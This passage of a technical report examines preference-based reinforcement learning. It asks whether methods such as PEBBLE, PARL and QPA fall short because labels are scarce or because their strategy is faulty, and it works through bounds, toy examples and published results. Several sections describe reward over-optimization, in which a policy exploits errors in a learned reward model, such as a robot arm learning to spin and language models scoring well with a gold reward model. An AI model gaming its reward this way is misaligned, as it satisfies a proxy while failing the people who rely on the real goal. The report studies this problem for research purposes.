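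A similar ambiguity arises if people attend more to some comparisons than to others, or have a default answer. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), any candidate reward can then explain the same choice probabilities, given suitable defaults, so more labels of the same kind don't help. Learning can also fail even when comparisons connect all the states. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a three-state example of this, in which the labels reflect both a state's own reward and its usefulness for reaching later reward. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $M = 10$, the best policy earns an average of 0.75 per step, while the policy for the learned reward earns −1.

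PARL's concern about the source of the data is most convincing when the reward model can't express the true reward. Suppose a robot chooses a speed $s$ and pays a known effort cost of $2s^2$. The true reward for each unit of speed is 4 up to a speed of 0.5 and 1 beyond that, but the reward model can only learn one value per unit for all speeds. The best speed is 0.5, with a true return of 1.5. If all the comparisons come from slow early movement, the model learns a value of 4 and the robot runs at speed 1, for a true return of 0.5. More comparisons of slow movement would never change this.

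Comparisons on both sides of 0.5 would give a value between 1 and 4. A value of 2.5 leads to a speed of 0.625 and a return of 1.34, close to the best. Fresh data can move the robot to that speed, but not if training discards all the old data. At speed 1, the latest comparisons would all concern fast movement and give a value of 1. The robot would then slow to 0.25, learn a value of 4 again and return to speed 1.

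### A test of PARL's joint objective

PARL's objective is directly comparable to the ordinary one when all the conditions hold. The following example is original to this report.

An agent can produce two trajectories, with true returns of 1 and 0. The teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model, so it prefers the better one with probability $q = 0.731$. The reward model has one parameter, $d$, the learned difference in return, whose correct value is 1. The policy is trained with an entropy bonus, so it picks the better trajectory only with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. As in PARL, the policy for the current reward model generates both trajectories in each pair.

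The two members are the same trajectory with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The model then has to predict 50/50, which gives a log-likelihood of −0.693. Otherwise the pair contains one of each. The joint objective is therefore

$$G(d) = -\big[p^2+(1-p)^2\big]\log 2 \;+\; 2p(1-p)\big[q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\big],$$

where $p$ is both the policy's probability of picking the better trajectory and the model's probability that the teacher prefers it.

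| Learned difference $d$ | Chance that the two trajectories differ | Log-likelihood when they differ | Joint objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.428 | −0.5863 | −0.6474 |
| 1.0 (correct) | 0.393 | −0.5822 | −0.6495 |

The model predicts the teacher's preferences better at the correct value whenever the two trajectories in a pair differ. But the joint objective is higher at 0.8, very near its peak, because the less decisive policy produces fewer pairs of identical trajectories. Maximizing the objective therefore preserves the ranking of the trajectories but understates the difference between them. The resulting policy picks the better trajectory 69% of the time instead of 73%, so its average true return falls from 0.73 to 0.69.

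The error comes entirely from the gradient term that PARL adds. At $d = 1$, the ordinary likelihood gradient is zero and the extra term is about −0.02, which pushes $d$ down. A method that always queries the current policy's behavior but omits the extra term would settle at the correct value. The example therefore counts against the extra term, but it shows no harm from PARL's other correction, which replaces stale comparisons.

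If the policy had no entropy bonus, it would always choose the trajectory with the higher learned return. Both members of every pair would then be identical, and the objective would be −0.693 for every nonzero $d$, so it would be the same for the right ranking and the wrong one. Random starting positions would give a real robot more varied pairs. PARL's general formulation also allows a separate penalty or prior on the reward parameters, which could break the tie but would add no information from the teacher.

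The problem gets worse with a third trajectory, although one could reasonably object that nobody asks a teacher to compare a trajectory with itself. With true returns of 2, 1 and 0, and everything else as before, the true reward gives a joint objective of −0.613. A reward model can get arbitrarily close to −0.590 by giving the middle trajectory a low enough return and setting the other two about 1.1 apart. The policy then almost never produces the middle trajectory, so the labels that would expose the mistake disappear from the objective. The objective also has a lower local maximum, at about −0.598, where all three trajectories are ranked correctly, and an algorithm that starts from a sensible reward might well stop there.

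The problem is what PARL optimizes, not bilevel optimization itself. In the tax example, the government cared about revenue, so its derivative had to include the household's response. A reward designer cares about the agent's true return, but the upper level of PARL's preference-learning problem measures how well the reward model predicts the teacher's preferences. A reward model can therefore score better by steering the agent toward comparisons that are easier to predict, which changes which reward is best under PARL's objective.

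An appendix to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, by Ruizhe Shi and colleagues, works out what happens with the true return at the upper level. Their policy maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, and they differentiate its true performance, penalty included, with respect to the reward parameters $\phi$. The result has the same gradient as

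$$\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\Big[\big((r^\star(y)-r^\star(y')) - (r_\phi(y)-r_\phi(y'))\big)^2\Big],$$

to be minimized, where the responses $y$ and $y'$ come from the current policy and the program holds that policy fixed while it differentiates. In the two-trajectory example this gives a gradient proportional to $p(1-p)(1-d)$, which is zero at the correct difference. Taking full account of the policy's response thus leads back to fresh comparisons without PARL's extra term.

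The ordinary likelihood gradient differs from this one in that it uses the stored pairs and compares probabilities instead of reward differences. Near the correct answer, comparing probabilities mainly gives less weight to pairs with a large difference in reward. Shi and colleagues discuss a sampling scheme that compensates by drawing more of those pairs. They warn that the approximation behind it can fail when the reward model fits poorly, which is also when the choice of data matters most.

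### Fresh comparisons and scarce labels

A defender of PARL can accept this and reply that nobody has unlimited labels. With a fixed number of labels, it makes sense to ask about behavior that affects the policy's next decision. If the teacher compares the same two segments $n$ times, the standard error of the estimated difference in return is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,q(1-q)}$. For $q = 0.731$, a hundred labels on one pair give an error of about 0.23, whereas a hundred labels spread evenly over ten unrelated pairs give an error of about 0.71 on each. If nine of those pairs compare ways of falling over that the robot no longer exhibits, 90 of the hundred labels are wasted.

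Fresh queries also reveal which behavior the reward model overrates, because the policy moves toward that behavior and it soon comes up for comparison. Neither advantage requires the score-function term, and neither guarantees that the policy will try behavior that the reward model underrates.

Theorists who study learning during training therefore tend to combine fresh data with deliberate exploration. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues start from an existing set of comparisons that may be biased or come from an unreliable judge, and add exploration guided by uncertainty about the reward and the environment. They prove a bound on the final policy's expected shortfall. In *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, Jia (2026) compares a response from the latest policy with one from a second policy, trained to produce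 responses unlike those already compared. PARL draws both trajectories from the same policy, so its objective has no similar way to cover behavior the agent has stopped producing.

### When maximum likelihood fails

Limited coverage can lead to a bad policy even when there are many labels. Suppose A is the best action, and the teacher has compared A with B a million times but C with A only once. C's true return is 1 point lower than A's, so C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood makes C's estimated return as high as the model allows, and the agent chooses C and loses a point. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.27 points, and another million comparisons of A and B wouldn't reduce it.

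Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that this can happen when the reward is linear in known features, $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, and the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the maximum likelihood estimate satisfies

$$\lVert\hat\theta - \theta^\star\rVert_{\Sigma} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

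where $d$ is now the number of features, $n$ the number of labels, and $C$ a constant that depends on the range of the rewards. The subscript $\Sigma$ means that the error counts only in directions along which the compared options differ. If no comparison varies a feature, its weight could be anything, and the bound would still hold.

In one constructed problem with four actions, the policy based on maximum likelihood falls at least 0.1 short of the optimum on average, for every $n$ above 1. This is consistent with the identification argument, because the estimate would eventually be right if every pair received a fixed positive share of the labels. A permanent failure therefore requires some important comparison to remain rare or absent.

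Their remedy is pessimism. The method considers all the parameter values that are reasonably consistent with the labels and judges each policy by the worst of them:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \min_{\theta\in\Theta}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\theta^\top(\phi(s,\pi(s)) - v)\big],$$

where $\Theta$ is the set of plausible parameters and $v$ is a reference point, such as the most common features in the data. After one comparison C's return could be very low, so the agent stays with A. In the four-action problem, the pessimistic policy's shortfall falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The price is that if C were in fact the best action, the agent would miss it. Pessimism therefore needs good coverage of the best policy, but it can tolerate poor coverage of bad ones.

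Many language-model developers already do something similar when they penalize the policy for moving far from the original model, and Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as justifying this practice. PEBBLE has no such penalty. While it is still collecting labels, later queries can correct an overrated behavior. After the last labeling session, the agent is free to exploit whatever errors remain, much as the Reacher arm did when it learned to spin.

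A low average error on the training data does little to prevent this. If a behavior makes up 0.1% of the data and the model overrates it by 100 points, that mistake adds only 0.1 to the average error, yet the policy may choose the behavior every time. To rule out a 1-point overestimate for that behavior, the average error would have to be below 0.001. This is why *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates a reward model by the true reward of the policy trained on it instead of by its prediction error on the original data.

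Optimization can also exploit random errors. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) considers a learned reward equal to the true reward plus independent noise. If the true reward and the noise are both normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, a response that scores 4 has an expected true reward of 2, because on average noise contributes half of the score. Optimizing harder for high scores widens the gap between the score and the expected true reward.

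### Limits that apply to every strategy

Some of the shortfall at a given label budget is unavoidable. Theorists often measure it by regret, here the total true return that an algorithm loses relative to the optimal policy over $K$ episodes. Jia proves that when the reward depends linearly on $d$ features of a whole response, every algorithm has expected regret of at least order $d\sqrt K$ on some reward function. When the reward depends on features at each of $H$ steps, the bound is of order $dH\sqrt K$. These bounds hold even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the reward model can express the true reward.

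Jia's algorithm uses one label per episode, so $K$ also counts labels, unlike the $T$ in PARL's convergence theorem. Regret of order $d\sqrt K$ means an average loss of order $d/\sqrt K$ per episode, and halving that loss takes four times as many labels. The same bound applies to a bilevel method with exact second derivatives. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022) gives a similar bound for recommendation systems that observe only which of two items a user prefers. For some user, the regret after a large number of rounds $T$ is at least about $0.034\,(d-1)\sqrt T$.

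These are worst cases over possible rewards, and Walker's reward may be much easier to learn, so we can't infer from them how many labels PEBBLE needed. Jia's own method has regret of at most order $\kappa d\sqrt K$, ignoring logarithms, which leaves a gap of a factor of $\kappa$. This factor reflects how little information a label gives when one option almost always wins, and it is about 150 for reward differences of up to 5 points.

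The number of labels also trades off against their coverage. Zhu and colleagues show that on their hardest problems no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than a constant times

$$\Lambda\sqrt{d/n},$$

where $\Lambda$ grows as the data cover the optimal policy less well. If $\Lambda$ doubles, the method needs four times as many labels for the same guarantee. A better way of choosing queries may therefore be worth as much as a larger budget.

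Some labeling errors prevent even this slow improvement. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) constructs two problems with opposite best actions in which the teacher answers every query by a fair coin toss. The answers can't help an algorithm tell the problems apart, so any algorithm picks the wrong action half the time, averaged over the two problems. If the teacher's choice probabilities deviate from the true ones by a total of $\omega$ over all the episodes, the expected regret is about $\omega/2$. If the deviation is the same size in every episode, the expected loss per episode therefore never shrinks.

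### Methods that agree in the limit

Shi and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of what two strategies do with unlimited labels and with few. They contrast the usual two-stage method, which fits a reward model and then trains a policy on it, with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on the comparisons directly and treats the change in its response probabilities as an implicit reward. The online version of DPO draws new pairs from the current policy as it learns. With unlimited labels and perfect optimization, the outcome depends on what the networks can express:

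| The reward model can express the true reward | The policy can express the best policy | Result with unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | The two-stage method finds the best policy available; DPO can do worse, and online data need not help |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum; the two-stage method can fall short |
| No | No | Either can win; if both have equivalent restrictions, they tie, and online DPO can beat both |

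When both networks are good enough, the training strategy doesn't affect the final result, as the identification argument suggests. In the last row, fresh data can improve the outcome even with unlimited labels, which is the kind of case PARL needs. But this result shows only that such problems exist, and the improvement comes from sampling the current policy, without a score-function term.

With finite labels, the two methods can differ greatly even if both networks are good enough. In one constructed task, a model outputs two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features. A reward model can take advantage of this and needs on the order of $k\log d$ labels to bring its error down to a fixed level. DPO needs on the order of $d$, because its parameters for the first token must also account for the rewards that the second token is likely to bring, and these can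 involve all the features. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 5$, that is roughly 35 against 1,000, before constants. (The analysis assumes that both methods already know the parameters for the second token.)

With a budget of 200 labels, it is accurate to say either that DPO has the wrong strategy or that it has too few labels. Shi and colleagues found a similar difference in practice when they trained versions of GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons of chatbot responses. The fewer comparisons they used, the more the separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit one, on labels for both overall quality and safety.

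## What changes when the method changes and the number of labels does not

If PEBBLE does badly with 100 labels, researchers can give it more labels, as in the label sweeps, or change how it uses the ones it has. Other experiments in simulated control keep the number of labels fixed and change the method. Some of these changes help a great deal. An improvement at a single budget is consistent with Chakraborty and colleagues' view that the alignment strategy is at fault, but also with a shortage of labels, because a better method can make up for having too few.

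### Removing parts of PEBBLE

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with and without some of its parts on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot that has to walk. Every version had 1,400 labels and ten runs. Relabeling the rewards in the replay buffer improved performance significantly. Adding the exploration phase at the start of training as well made learning faster and final performance better.

The complete method matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. So 1,400 labels were enough for this task, and the reduced versions did worse because of how they used the labels.

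Relabeling and the exploration phase probably help for different reasons. Without relabeling, the agent can't properly exploit even a good reward model, so much of the loss from removing it belongs in the last term of the gap, the learner's failure to optimize its learned reward. The exploration phase makes the first labels more informative.

Relabeling updates the rewards attached to old experience, but the reward model still trains on old comparisons, which is the kind of staleness that PARL criticizes.

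In the same tests, the agent learned more from labels on longer segments than from labels on single steps. Two methods given the same number of labels may therefore have received quite different amounts of information.

### Which segments to compare, and when

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues varied how PEBBLE chooses its queries, again on Quadruped, with 1,000 and 2,000 labels and ten runs. Different versions chose pairs at random, pairs the reward model was unsure about, or pairs that differed as much as possible from one another. Choosing uncertain pairs gave the highest returns, while choosing dissimilar pairs was no better than choosing at random.

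When the teacher could declare ties, choosing uncertain pairs produced more ties but still led to higher returns, so the pairs that most often got a clear answer were evidently not the most useful ones to ask about. But the benefit depends on the task. In the original PEBBLE experiments, choosing uncertain pairs gave no extra gain on Walker or Cheetah and made little difference on the easier robot-arm tasks.

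B-Pref also varied the timing of queries while keeping the total the same. One schedule started with half the usual number of queries per session and increased it later, and another started with twice the usual number and reduced it later. Neither gave a big gain on most tasks. The lack of a big gain from later queries might suggest that outdated labels are not a major problem, but the evidence is limited because the program draws segments from stored experience, so a late query can still be about old behavior.

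### Asking about recent behavior

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, changed where the segments come from. They begin with a toy task in which a point must cross a plane to reach a goal, and the teacher answers only eight queries about five-step segments. PEBBLE's usual selection rules often picked segments from places that the current policy rarely visited. Picking recent segments performed much better with the same number of labels.

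On larger tasks, PEBBLE drew its queries from the latest 100 episodes. Hu and colleagues reduced this to the latest 10 on most tasks. On Walker, feedback sessions come about every 20 episodes, so with the smaller window every new query concerns behavior since the previous session. The old labels stay in the training set, so the reward model doesn't have to learn from only a handful of comparisons.

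PEBBLE improved considerably on three locomotion tasks when the only change was to limit its queries to current behavior. This is one of the tests missing from the PARL experiments. The result supports PARL's criticism of stale comparisons, at least when labels are few, and the improvement required no second derivatives or score-function term.

The full method, QPA, makes two further changes. Half of the experience used to update the critic comes from recent episodes, and each labeled pair of segments yields 20 shorter pairs, much like the cropping in SURF. To motivate the focus on recent behavior, Hu and colleagues give a bound on the error in the critic:

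$$\lVert Q_r^\pi - \hat Q \rVert_{d^\pi} \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha.$$

$Q_r^\pi$ is the policy's value under the true reward, $\hat Q$ is the critic's estimate, $\epsilon$ is the average error of the learned reward, and $\alpha$ is the critic's own error in evaluating that reward. All averages are over $d^\pi$, the behavior of the current policy. The proof needs $d^\pi$ to be a long-run distribution, which another step of the policy would leave unchanged. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average reward error of 0.01 can increase the error in value by as much as 1. The bound covers only the current policy, so it can't guarantee that the learned reward is accurate for the behavior the policy tries next.

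In these experiments, performance declined when 20% or 50% of the queries came from the whole replay buffer, even though theory gives reasons to compare some unfamiliar behavior too. Random old segments are a poor substitute for deliberate exploration because they reveal a better way of moving only by luck.

Stale queries can't explain every gap, though. Hu and colleagues point out that on-policy methods naturally draw their queries from the current policy's behavior. Preference PPO is on-policy, yet it fell short of its oracle even with more labels than PEBBLE had.

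### QPA at several label budgets

Hu and colleagues compared PEBBLE, SURF and QPA on nine tasks, with five runs each. They gave every method the same number of labels from an error-free scripted teacher, and varied that number on four of the tasks. The table shows normalized returns calculated from their averages, with soft actor-critic trained on the true reward as the oracle.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
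|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Walker, walking | 100 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Walker, walking | 150 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Cheetah, running | 60 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Cheetah, running | 140 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Quadruped, running | 600 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
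| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.93 |

QPA had the highest average in every row. On Walker it did better with 60 labels than PEBBLE did with 150. The number of labels mattered just as clearly. On Humanoid, doubling it took PEBBLE from almost nothing to about three quarters of the oracle's return, while switching to QPA at 5,000 labels gained only 0.10. (The oracle itself scored only 503 on Humanoid, so a return close to the oracle's isn't necessarily good there.)

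As labels were added, QPA's lead over PEBBLE shrank from 0.49 to 0.31 on Walker and from 0.36 to 0.13 on Quadruped, which one would expect if PEBBLE mainly lacked labels. On Cheetah the lead fell and then stayed about level, and on Humanoid it grew. These estimates are not very precise, because each setting had only five runs. Even the narrowing on Walker is only about one and a half times its standard error.

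The results on three Meta-World tasks are even noisier. With 3,000 labels on Door Open, PEBBLE succeeded 80% of the time, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, and QPA succeeded 84% of the time, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The oracle succeeded 100% of the time.

Using SURF's official code, Hu and colleagues found that it did worse than PEBBLE on all three of these tasks, although Park and colleagues had found it better on all six of theirs. Even the ranking of two methods at equal budgets can therefore change when another group repeats the comparison.

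Experience without labels can also make each label more useful. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) first train a network to predict the consequences of actions, then build the reward model on the network's learned representation. They report that on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, 50 labels gave the same performance as 500 did with existing methods. The model learns how the robot moves from the prediction task, so it only has to learn from the labels which movements the teacher prefers. If 50 labels are enough for this method, the older methods needed more only because they used labels inefficiently.

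### Training the reward and the policy together

None of these changes involves the term that PARL adds to the gradient. Two-level methods come closer to testing it. Meta-Reward-Net (Liu et al., 2022) trains the policy and the critic on the current reward model at the lower level. At the upper level, it adjusts the reward model according to how well the critic predicts the preference labels.

Hu and colleagues ran Meta-Reward-Net on locomotion tasks under the same conditions as QPA. QPA did better on most of them, and Meta-Reward-Net improved when it received recent queries. So the choice of comparisons still mattered with a two-level method. This isn't a direct test of PARL, because PARL's upper level scores the reward model's predictions instead of the critic's.

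*Principled Penalty-Based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, by Shen, Yang and Chen, is closer to PARL and avoids its second derivatives. Instead of requiring the policy to be optimal for the current reward model, the method adds a penalty for falling short of that optimum:

$$\min_{\nu,\theta}\; f(\nu,\theta) + \lambda\big[\max_{\theta'} V(\nu,\theta') - V(\nu,\theta)\big].$$

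Here $f$ is the upper-level loss, $V$ is the policy's return under the reward model, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the method penalizes a suboptimal policy.

The earlier example of a robot that chooses its speed shows how the penalty recovers PARL's extra term. There $V = \nu\theta - 2\theta^2$, so the best speed is $\nu/4$. If each unit of speed adds 2 to the upper-level loss and $\lambda = 10$, the speed that minimizes the loss plus the penalty is $\nu/4 - 0.05$. The derivative of the penalty with respect to $\nu$ is then $10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$. PARL's formula gives the same result, because raising $\nu$ by one unit raises the best speed by 1/4, and each unit of speed adds 2 to the loss. The penalty method needs only first derivatives and a good estimate of the best policy for the current reward.

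Shen and colleagues tested their penalty method against Christiano and colleagues' method on three Atari games, giving both only a few labeled pairs from an error-free scripted teacher. On Seaquest, the two methods reached about the same level, though the older one was less stable. On BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man, the penalty method did better and was comparable to the oracle, an on-policy agent trained on the true reward.

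That is the best support here for accounting for the policy's response, and it comes from a group other than PARL's. But on BeamRider, Christiano and colleagues' agents had already matched or come close to the oracle with 3,300 labels, so more labels might have removed the older method's shortfall on that game.

A more recent method gets rid of the Hessian differently. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, add an entropy bonus to the lower level. If the policy network is flexible enough, the best policy has a known form, $\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the weight on entropy. Its response to a change in the reward parameters is then

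$$\nabla_\nu \log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{\tau}\big(\nabla_\nu Q(s,a) - \nabla_\nu V(s)\big).$$

Both gradients on the right are discounted sums of the reward model's gradient along the agent's future behavior, so a program can learn them the way it learns an ordinary critic, with the reward's gradient in place of the reward. But this critic needs one output for every reward parameter, and each of PEBBLE's reward networks has more than 130,000 parameters.

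Saxena and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to reduce the squared gradient of the upper objective to $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$, apart from errors caused by the networks' limits. The previous best result was $1/\epsilon^3$. But each reward update uses a new batch of trajectories from the current policy. With about $1/\epsilon$ updates and $1/\epsilon$ comparisons in each, the number of labels also grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is 10,000 labels, ignoring constant factors, or a hundred times as many as Hu and colleagues used on Walker.

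*Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise assumes that the learner can generate trajectories from its current policies and request feedback on them. Its analysis holds even if the preference model is wrong, so convergence implies little about the true return. These methods make PARL's gradient easier to compute, but their theorems don't show how best to use a small number of labels.

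### Joint training that also uses demonstrations

*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares joint training with training in stages on three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Both methods received 20,000 preferences and 10,000 demonstrations, with three runs each. The staged method trained an initial policy on the demonstrations, then fitted its reward model to the preferences alone. The joint method fitted one reward model to both kinds of data and performed better by the end of training, even though it started from a random policy.

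The benefit probably comes from the demonstrations. Li and colleagues show that if the demonstrations get no weight, their two-level problem separates into ordinary reward fitting followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. Their preference dataset is fixed, so changing the policy doesn't change the comparisons, and PARL's extra term would be zero.

The demonstrations were also much better than the behavior in the preference data. On HalfCheetah, they averaged a true return of 11,635, compared with 9,434 for the preferred trajectories and 7,226 for the rejected ones. They came from an agent trained on the true reward, so the joint reward model learned from near-oracle behavior that was missing from the staged model's data, even though both methods used the same number of labels.

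No other group seems to have published a rerun of A-PARL. The reversal between SURF and PEBBLE is a good reason to do one, with a stated label budget and both with and without the score-function term.

### Why one budget can't settle it

In Hu and colleagues' Walker results, changing the method and adding labels together raised the score by less than the sum of their separate gains. With 60 labels, PEBBLE scored 205. Switching to QPA raised the score to 672, a gain of 467. Giving PEBBLE 90 more labels instead raised it to 571, a gain of 365. Both changes together gave a score of 862. Adding the separate gains would have given about 1,038, which is above both the oracle's 949 and Walker's maximum of 1,000.

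The two remedies partly correct the same errors, so the total improvement of 657 points can't be divided uniquely between them. Changing the method accounts for 467 points (71%) if it comes first, but only 292 points (44%) if it comes after adding labels. The improvement from a new method at a single number of labels therefore does not measure how much of the gap the old strategy caused.

What can be settled is whether the old method would eventually catch up. That requires running both methods at several budgets, including one large enough for their curves to level off. Here are two invented sets of normalized returns:

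| Explanation | Method | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few labels | Old | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Too few labels | New | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Faulty strategy | Old | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Faulty strategy | New | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

At 1,000 labels, the new method leads by 0.12 in one case and 0.20 in the other, so results at that label count alone fit either explanation. At 10,000 labels, it leads by 0.01 if the old method had too few labels, but by 0.31 if the old strategy was faulty. At 100 labels, its lead is larger in the shortage case, so a large gain from very few labels is not evidence of a faulty strategy.

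If both methods leveled off at about 0.66, neither explanation would be enough. The likely causes would then include a missing input, a systematically biased teacher or a learner that can't exploit its reward model.

The largest budget also gives the most reliable comparison. Normalized returns in Hu and colleagues' Walker experiments typically had a standard deviation of about 0.15 between runs, so with five runs per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is about 0.09. With an error of that size, we can distinguish a lead of 0.01 from one of 0.31, but not 0.12 from 0.20.

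A fair test would also keep the number of feedback sessions fixed as the budget grows, as Lee and colleagues did in their Walker sweep, so that a bigger budget doesn't also mean more recent labels. Hu and colleagues list ten labels per session for Walker. At that rate, 60 labels would run out after six sessions and 150 after fifteen, so some of the improvement might come from the later feedback. Both methods also need the same oracle and enough environment steps to level off. Scripted labels are almost free, so the main expense is computing. Testing two methods at three budgets, with ten runs each, takes 60 training runs per task, plus the oracle's.

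### The closest published studies

Hu and colleagues come closest to this design, with three methods, an oracle and up to four label budgets (four on Cheetah, where they also tried 250 labels). But their largest budget on Walker is only two and a half times the smallest, and PEBBLE is still improving at the largest budget. They kept budgets low because differences in label efficiency are easier to see there. Two sweeps described earlier cover wider ranges. Park and colleagues tested 50 to 400 labels on Walker, and Ni and colleagues tested 150 to 1,000 on two robot-arm tasks.

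On Walker, PEBBLE's normalized return rises from 0.22 with 60 labels to 0.60 with 150 in Hu and colleagues' experiments, and it matched the oracle with 1,400 in Lee and colleagues' sweep. QPA already had 0.91 with 150 labels, so it had little room to stay ahead of PEBBLE as labels were added. The two groups used different rules for choosing queries, and perhaps different code, but together their results point much more to a shortage of labels than to a faulty strategy.

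This makes Walker a poor task for showing that PEBBLE's strategy causes a lasting loss. A better test of A-PARL would use a task on which ordinary reward learning has stopped improving. Tien and colleagues' Reacher is a candidate, since the success rate there was still only 10% with more than 52,000 labels. If A-PARL succeeded on Reacher while PEBBLE stayed near 10%, with or without fresh queries, the score-function term would have produced an improvement that more labels had not.

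## Tests in language models where the true reward is known

Nobody has written a reward function for a good summary or a helpful answer, so measuring the alignment gap in a language model requires a stand-in for the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a large reward model trained on human judgments. This "gold" model scores pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a program labels the higher-scoring response as preferred. A second reward model learns from the labels alone. A language model then trains on the learned reward, and the gold model scores its responses. Training another copy of the language model directly on the gold reward would produce an oracle policy, but researchers often skip this step.

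### How the set-up differs from robot tasks

An episode is a single choice. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the reward comes once, at the end. The language model is also competent from the start, because developers have already trained it on example responses. Further training usually penalizes it for moving away from this starting model $\pi_0$, in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

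$$K = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. $K$ is 0 for an unchanged model. It is $\log 2$, or 0.69, for a model that has dropped half of its responses, by probability, and doubled the chance of each of the others.

In most of these experiments, all the labels compare responses written before training begins, and the gold model isn't used to label any more after that. PARL's criticism of stale comparisons should therefore apply fully. The learned reward model is also often much smaller than the gold model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model had 6 billion parameters and the learned ones had between 3 million and 3 billion. A small network may be unable to express the gold reward, and some error would then remain no matter how many labels were collected.

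The gold model stands in for human judges, so a response that exploits one of its flaws counts as good. Gao and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to real human judges, partly because different reward models' scores are correlated.

### Over-optimization and the number of labels

Gao and colleagues optimized the learned reward in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-$n$, in which the language model writes $n$ responses and the learned reward picks one. Best-of-$n$ involves no training, and its divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for a thousand responses. With $d = \sqrt K$, the gold score followed

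$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and on the method of optimization. Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$ and is back to zero at $d = 5$, although the learned reward has risen throughout. This is over-optimization. For a policy that stops at the peak, the last term of the alignment gap is negative. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model.

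More labels raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, whereas PEBBLE had matched its oracle on Walker with 1,400. Training on the same labels four times instead of once didn't change the gold score, but using four times as many labels once each improved it substantially. The reward models evidently needed more labels rather than more training on the same ones.

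With the number of labels fixed at 90,000 and the alignment strategy unchanged, larger reward models also led to higher gold scores. The larger networks may have been able to express the gold reward better, or they may have learned more from each label. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the effect of fresh feedback. If training consists of $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, the final gold score rises by $\beta d\log k$, provided that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up. But $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same only if each round's reward model is as good as the first, which could take up to $k$ times as many labels. So the formula doesn't show how much fresh comparisons help when the total number of labels is fixed. They didn't test the prediction. Their main results also don't include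 a policy trained on the gold reward, so those results show how the gold score changes but not how large the alignment gap is.

They found no simple law for the effect of label count. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model responses as having independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the gain over the starting model can't exceed

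$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

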